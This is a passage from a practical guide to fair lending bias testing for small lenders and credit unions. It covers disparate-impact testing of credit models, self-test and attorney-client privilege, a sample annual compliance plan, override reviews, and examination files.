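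**Exemptions** are the simplest option. Siems recommends targeted ones for smaller banks and requirements tailored to a bank's size and complexity. An asset threshold would be easy to apply but could miss a small bank that lends nationwide through an online partner. It could also discourage growth, since research that Siems reviews found that banks near regulatory thresholds grow more slowly. A threshold based on how many applications a model decides each year would fit the risk better. The exemption should excuse small lenders from the statistical work but not from liability, though an exempt lender would then have less evidence if an applicant sued.

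A **safe harbor** would protect a lender that follows a specified procedure. Some industry commenters asked the CFPB for safe harbors, and ECOA already has a narrow version. To encourage lenders to test themselves, Congress in 1996 let them keep some results confidential if they correct the problems they find. The protection covers tests that create new information, such as sending trained testers to a branch, but excludes statistical analysis of existing loan files. Congress could extend it to model testing.

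A safe harbor should depend on whether the lender did the bias testing. If passing a significance test were enough, a lender with few applicants could qualify despite a wide gap between groups. A safe harbor under ECOA alone would also leave lenders exposed to claims under state law and fair housing law.

**Regulators could supply the tools.** The CFPB's free code for estimating race is a useful precedent, but small lenders also need help matching addresses, calculating gaps and interpreting the results. A state agency could offer a secure website where lenders upload applications and receive a standard report. The agency could then combine results from lenders that use the same score, which would help with small samples. Lenders would want to know beforehand whether examiners could use the results against them. The federal agencies are unlikely to build such a tool now that they reject disparate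 impact or no longer examine for it. Trade groups have begun to offer related training, such as ICBA's webinar for community banks on the basics of model risk management.

**Placing testing duties directly on vendors** would probably save the most. If 200 credit unions each paid $7,667 to test the same score, they would spend about $1.5 million. A vendor could spend $200,000 on one thorough test and recover the cost by charging each of them $1,000. The vendor also has the code, the training data and data on far more applicants. Community bank executives who depend on AI vendors want regulatory standards that address the added risk (Ni, 2026, *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI*).

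The GAO has asked Congress since 2015 to consider letting the NCUA examine credit unions' technology vendors. The NCUA's chairman said in 2025 that this might reduce the quality and number of services available to credit unions. That could happen if vendors decided small customers were no longer worth the trouble, although bank regulators already have similar powers. Letting the NCUA examine vendors would not require them to test for bias, and the NCUA no longer looks for disparate impact. Congress or a state legislature would have to impose that requirement. Each lender would still need to check its own cutoffs and overrides, because a vendor's test of the score does not cover them.

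## Run a testing programme with a small staff

A credit union with one compliance officer can check its lending for bias in roughly 170 hours a year, mostly with a spreadsheet and free software. Every lender should check its denial notices, overrides and prices, because mistakes there can amount to disparate treatment. It is harder to decide whether to compare approval rates between groups, because the results are usually not confidential and a lender that finds a gap has to decide what to do about it.

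### Decide whether to test

Nicholls, McArthur and Kramer (2026) report in *Sharpen Your Edge* that some lenders have reduced or paused their disparate-impact testing. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) advises lenders to update their programs without gutting them. The firm reads the CFPB's rule as a signal that lenders may still estimate race and monitor outcomes, although the agency declined to give guidance on this.

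The main reason to keep testing is that a lender's liability could outlast current federal policy. An applicant denied a loan in December 2026 can generally sue under ECOA until December 2031, and courts may have restored disparate impact liability by then. Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* (2026) and Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* warn that future regulators could also examine today's lending, although Winthrop expects the rule to lower banks' litigation risk. Law firms profit from this kind of caution, but the five-year limit on lawsuits is set by the statute.

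The main reason not to test is that the results could be used against the lender. If a credit union finds an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.78 and does nothing, an applicant's lawyers could later obtain the spreadsheet and argue that management knew about the gap. But even if the credit union never tests, the same lawyers could obtain the loan files and estimate race themselves. The credit union would then first learn of the gap in court, with no evidence that it had ever considered an alternative.

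Testing can also tempt a lender to make changes based on race. The NCUA's examination checklist includes Regulation B's ban on considering race in any aspect of a credit transaction. Measuring a gap is unlikely to break that rule, but lowering a cutoff to reach a target for one group might.

A lender that makes mortgages, or that lends in a state such as New Jersey, should compare its credit decisions across groups every year. The decision is less clear-cut for a lender that makes only car and personal loans in a state without a clear disparate-impact law, but it should run the comparison if its chief executive is prepared to act on the results. If management has already decided to change nothing, the comparison would mostly create evidence against the lender.

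Even that lender should look for disparate treatment. Of the seven fair lending cases the NCUA referred to the Justice Department during one five-year period, four involved marital status and two involved age, according to CUInsight's *Fair lending compliance isn't just a bank problem*. A comparison of approvals by race would probably have missed those six.

### What the self-test privilege covers

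Regulation B lets a lender withhold the results of some tests from regulators and from applicants who sue under ECOA. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* sets four conditions:

1. The lender runs the test voluntarily.
2. It designs and uses the test specifically to check its compliance with ECOA or Regulation B.
3. The test creates information that the lender could not get from its loan files or other credit records.
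4. If the results show that a violation is more likely than not, the lender takes appropriate corrective action.

For example, a credit union might send two testers with similar made-up finances, one married and one single, to ask about a car loan. The loan officer's answers are new information, so the privilege can cover them. If the officer quotes the single tester a higher rate, the credit union has to fix the likely cause, perhaps by retraining the officer and rewriting its pricing policy. It does not have to search old files for other people who overpaid.

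An ordinary comparison of approval rates does not meet the third condition. The official commentary excludes statistical analysis of existing loan files from the privilege, even if the lender summarizes or reorganizes the data. BISG estimates come from names and addresses in the same files, so they probably do not count as new information either. The Fair Housing Act regulations contain a similar privilege with the same exclusion, as the text on CustomsMobile shows.

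A lender could create new data by asking applicants their race, which Regulation B permits for a self-test. It is less clear how far the privilege would protect the resulting approval rates, since the approvals come from loan files. The 2026 amendment adds another problem, because a self-test has to measure compliance with ECOA or Regulation B, and the CFPB now says that ECOA does not cover disparate impact. A court might therefore decide that a survey meant to find disparate impact is not a self-test, in which case the lender may have had no right to ask about race. A lender should get legal advice before starting such a survey.

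Even when the privilege is valid, the lender must still disclose that it ran a test, along with the method, scope and dates. It loses the privilege if it voluntarily gives the results to a regulator or uses them in its defense, though it may share them with a compliance consultant. The privilege does not apply to a lawsuit brought only under state law, so the lender would have to ask the court to limit who sees the results.

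### What attorney-client privilege adds

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. It can cover a lawyer's opinion on whether a gap is likely to be illegal, but not the underlying loan files, which the other side can analyze for itself. Copying a lawyer on a routine compliance report does not make the report privileged.

Attorney-client privilege sometimes extends to a consultant who helps the lawyer. A court order on Justia explains that it applies only if the client is seeking the lawyer's advice, not the consultant's. McDonald Hopkins' *Use caution retaining vendors to investigate Matters Requiring Attention* recommends that banks consult a lawyer before hiring a consultant to investigate an examination finding. A lender that wants confidential help with a suspected violation should have its lawyer hire and direct the consultant.

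Sharing documents with regulators carries its own risks. Federal law generally lets a bank or credit union give its regulator privileged material without losing the privilege against other people. Presnell on Privileges' *Court Rejects Privilege Protection for Bank’s Communications with Navigant Consulting* (2021) describes a case in which a court rejected a bank's argument that this protection covered what it had told its consultant because the consultant was acting for the OCC. Regulators have also claimed that they can force lenders to hand over privileged documents, which seven law firms disputed in a memorandum, according to WilmerHale's *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* (2018).

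A small lender should write up its routine tests assuming a court will read them. The compliance officer can record the numbers, the known limits of the data and the next step, and leave legal conclusions to a lawyer. Keeping the tests secret can also hurt the lender. A New Jersey mortgage lender that needs to prove a less discriminatory alternative was not available will want to show the court its tests, and it generally cannot rely on part of an analysis while withholding the rest.

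### Five ways to get the work done

The hours below are rough estimates of the lender's own time for one annual comparison of 2,000 applications. They are illustrations, not published figures.

| Option | Lender's hours | Good for | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house spreadsheet | 30 | Approval rates, prices and overrides by age, or by race where mortgage applicants reported it | Estimate race easily for other loans, or retrain a model |
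| Spreadsheet plus open-source tools | 45 in the first year, 25 later | The same comparisons with estimated race | Interpret the results or correct bad data |
| Consultant | 15 | Regression, file review and an outside opinion | Make the lender's decisions or take over its liability |
| Vendor's report | 5 | Evidence about the score from a much larger sample | Test the lender's own cutoffs, overrides and prices |
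| Shared provider | 15 | Splitting the cost of an analyst and combining data on a common score | Assume that every member has the same rules and applicants |

Free tools cover most of the second option. The Census Bureau's online geocoder matches up to 10,000 addresses per upload, enough for 2,000 applications. The lender should check its privacy rules first and send only a row number and an address for each application. The wru package for the programming language R or the Surgeo package for Python can then estimate race. Someone has to install the software and notice problems, such as a third of the addresses failing to match. A compliance officer who has never used either language may need a day of help from a colleague or a local college.

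If an hour of the compliance officer's time costs $50, the 30 hours that a consultant saves in the first year are worth $1,500. Consultants usually quote a price for each job, and most will probably charge more than that, so the lender should hire one for skills it lacks and not simply to save time. It should ask for the formulas and the cleaned data as well as the report, so that it can repeat the test next year without paying again.

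Several credit unions could share an analyst through a service organization that they own. Credit unions that use the same score could learn more about it together than alone. As when pooling data from different years, the analyst should compare applicants within each credit union before combining the results. Each credit union would also need a contract that protects its members' data.

For most small lenders, the best combination is a spreadsheet with open-source race estimates, the vendor's report, and a few hours of a lawyer's or consultant's time if something looks wrong.

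### A year at a $500 million credit union

This plan is for a hypothetical federal credit union with $500 million in assets. It receives 2,000 applications a year: 1,100 for car loans, 750 for personal loans and credit cards, and 150 for home loans. It buys applicants' credit scores, refuses those who score below 600 and sends those who score between 600 and 680 to a loan officer. Its only compliance officer also handles compliance with every other consumer law.

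| When | Task | Hours | Data | Decision | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | Audit 25 denial notices; check new overrides, price exceptions and complaints | 40 (10 per quarter) | Notices, decision log, exception log | Compliance officer corrects errors or reports them to the chief executive | Audit sheet with the cause of each error |
| January–March | Renew the written standard, then compare last year's approvals and prices by group | 50 | All 2,000 applications | Chief executive confirms which gaps need further work | Data, calculations and signed summary |
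| April–June | Read the vendor's documents; test up to five other cutoffs if a gap needs work | 35 | Past scores, defaults and vendor reports | Chief executive accepts or refuses an alternative within 60 days | Options compared and reasons for the choice |
| July–September | Compare a year of overrides and price exceptions; read matched files | 25 | Exception log and loan files | Lending manager changes the rules or retrains staff | File comparisons and actions taken |
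| October–December | Check the rate sheet and fixed rules line by line; train staff; report to the board | 20 | Current policies, state law updates | Board approves next year's plan | Minutes and training list |
| **Total** | | **170** | | | |

The total is about 8 percent of a full-time job, or $8,500 at $50 an hour. In the first quarter, exporting and cleaning the data might take 15 of the 50 hours. For instance, withdrawn applications may carry the same code as denials, and a joint application may appear twice. Someone outside the lending department should recalculate one approval rate from the raw data before the chief executive sees the results.

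If 8 percent of applicants are Black, the credit union has about 88 Black applicants for car loans but only 12 for home loans. The officer can compare approval rates for the car loans, though the result will be imprecise. She should read the files for the home loans instead.

An officer with only 80 hours should keep the quarterly checks and the override review, which take 65 hours, and spend the other 15 on the rate sheet. These checks apply to every lender and are the most likely to matter in a federal examination. In a December 2025 webinar, the NCUA said it was focusing on overt discrimination and comparisons between applicants, according to Cooley's *Key Fair Lending Updates From the Fed's 2025 Interagency Webinar*. The Federal Reserve emphasized monitoring of discretionary lending and said its examiners still look at pricing disparities.

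### Overrides and exceptions by loan officers

A test of the score cannot show what loan officers do afterwards. Suppose 120 white and 80 Hispanic applicants to the credit union score below 600. The software refuses all of them, so the cutoff treats them alike. Loan officers then approve 18 of the white applicants and 4 of the Hispanic ones.

The rates are 15 percent and 5 percent, with a z of 2.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. But the credit union could easily miss the gap if it compared only overall approval rates. If it has 400 Hispanic applicants in total, equal treatment would have added only 8 approvals and raised their overall approval rate by 2 percentage points.

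The difference may have a good explanation. The 18 white applicants might have had larger down payments, for example. To find out, the officer needs a log with the following entries for every override:

- the date, score, loan officer and branch
- whether the officer approved someone who had failed or refused someone who had passed
- a specific reason and the document that supports it
- the name of the person who approved the exception

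The reason for an override should be specific enough for another officer to apply in the same way, such as "twelve months of on-time rent, confirmed by bank statements" rather than "good member". The compliance officer should then look for denied applicants who had the same strength but received no override, since a log of approved exceptions will not include them.

Price exceptions need the same treatment. Many lenders will match a competitor's rate if a borrower asks. If loan officers mention this mainly to people they know, borrowers with identical scores could pay different rates even though every discount in the log has a valid reason. The lender can check for this by asking each loan officer when they bring up rate matching and by calculating what share of borrowers in each group received a matched rate.

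When a pattern has no good explanation, the simplest fix is often to limit discretion. The credit union could turn its most common reasons for overrides into a written rule and apply it to everyone who narrowly fails. The NCUA treats frequent exceptions as a risk factor even when the policy is clear. *NCUA's Supervisory Priorities*, from America's Credit Unions, also advises members to document their reasons for any exception to loan policy.

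### Common failures and how to spot them

| Failure | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| An untested pricing rule | Nobody can say why a surcharge exists or when anyone last compared who pays it | Check every line of the rate sheet, then compare prices by group |
| Generic denial reasons | One phrase, such as "credit history", appears on most notices | Trace the phrase to the reason codes behind it and rewrite it |
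| A vendor certificate that nobody read | It covers an old version of the score, a different loan type or no stated cutoff | Record the version, groups and cutoff tested, and ask the vendor about anything missing |
| A gap without a decision | The same AIR of 0.82 appears two years running, with no memo in between | Name a person and a deadline, and record the reasons even if nothing changes |

Pricing rules can discriminate even when no model is involved. If a rate sheet uses the higher of two scores for married couples but the lower score for other joint applicants, two friends buying a car together would pay more than a married couple with the same scores. This is disparate treatment by marital status. A statistical test by race or sex might never find it, but a staff member could find it by reading the rate sheet, which would take a few minutes.

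Failing to record a decision is probably the most damaging of these mistakes, because it leaves the credit union with evidence of a problem and evidence that nobody dealt with it. A short note can be enough. The chief executive might write that the gap is based on 14 applicants, that the officer read all 14 files and found no unexplained difference, and that the credit union will test again in January.

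### A file that would satisfy an examiner

The best published template is the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Baseline Review Modules* (2026). The CFPB uses the modules only for institutions it examines, but a smaller lender can use the same questions. The agency removed references to disparate impact from the modules two days after the amendment to Regulation B took effect (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). Examiners still ask whether a lender tests its models for fair lending risk and checks how well they perform for each protected group.

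Regulators also ask how often overrides occur, whether employees' pay depends on loan prices, and how the lender chooses the reasons for a denial. The CFPB accepts a fair lending program that is part of ordinary compliance work, without a separate department, as long as it is comprehensive and suits the lender's size and risk.

NCUA's *Fair Lending Guide* (2025) is more practical for a credit union. A "no" on its checklists indicates a possible problem, and management can use it to focus a review on the riskiest areas. It does not cover state law. RATA Associates' *Fair Lending Self-Assessment* arranges a similar review in ten steps, in the order an examiner would follow.

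For the credit union in the illustration, the file could contain:

1. **A cover page** naming the person responsible and listing the loan products, the states and the laws that apply.
2. **Current policies**, including the written standard and the minutes in which the board approved them.
3. **The model inventory**, with a short note explaining how often the credit union validates each tool and why.
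4. **The four notice audits**, with the method for choosing denial reasons.
5. **The override and price exception log**, the yearly review of it and any changes that followed.
6. **Complaints and training records**, including training for the board.
7. **An issue log** showing when staff found each problem, who made the decision, the deadline and proof that someone finished the work.

The comparison of approval rates belongs in a folder separate from the examination file. In a letter to credit unions, NCUA chairman Kyle Hauptman wrote that examiners will no longer request or review a credit union's internal disparate-impact analysis. The credit union may still need that analysis for a state investigation or a lawsuit. Any privileged self-test should also stay out of the examination file, because handing over the results voluntarily would end the privilege.

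Good records can shorten an examination. Under the interagency procedures, which the NCUA still follows, examiners may compare fewer loan files when a lender has strong preventive measures. NCUA examiners also share their statistical results and ask for an explanation. A credit union can explain the results more easily if it has already read the files.

The credit union should keep the data and test records until ECOA's five-year limit has passed, and longer if it expects a lawsuit or investigation. The compliance software company Ncontracts reports that the Justice Department has sometimes examined even older data.

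Before an examination, the officer can test the file by choosing one denied applicant at random. Within about 15 minutes, someone who did not work on the application should be able to find the score, the model version, the cutoff in force on the day of the decision, any override and the notice. If the cutoff changed in June and nobody kept the old one, the credit union cannot show why it denied someone in May.
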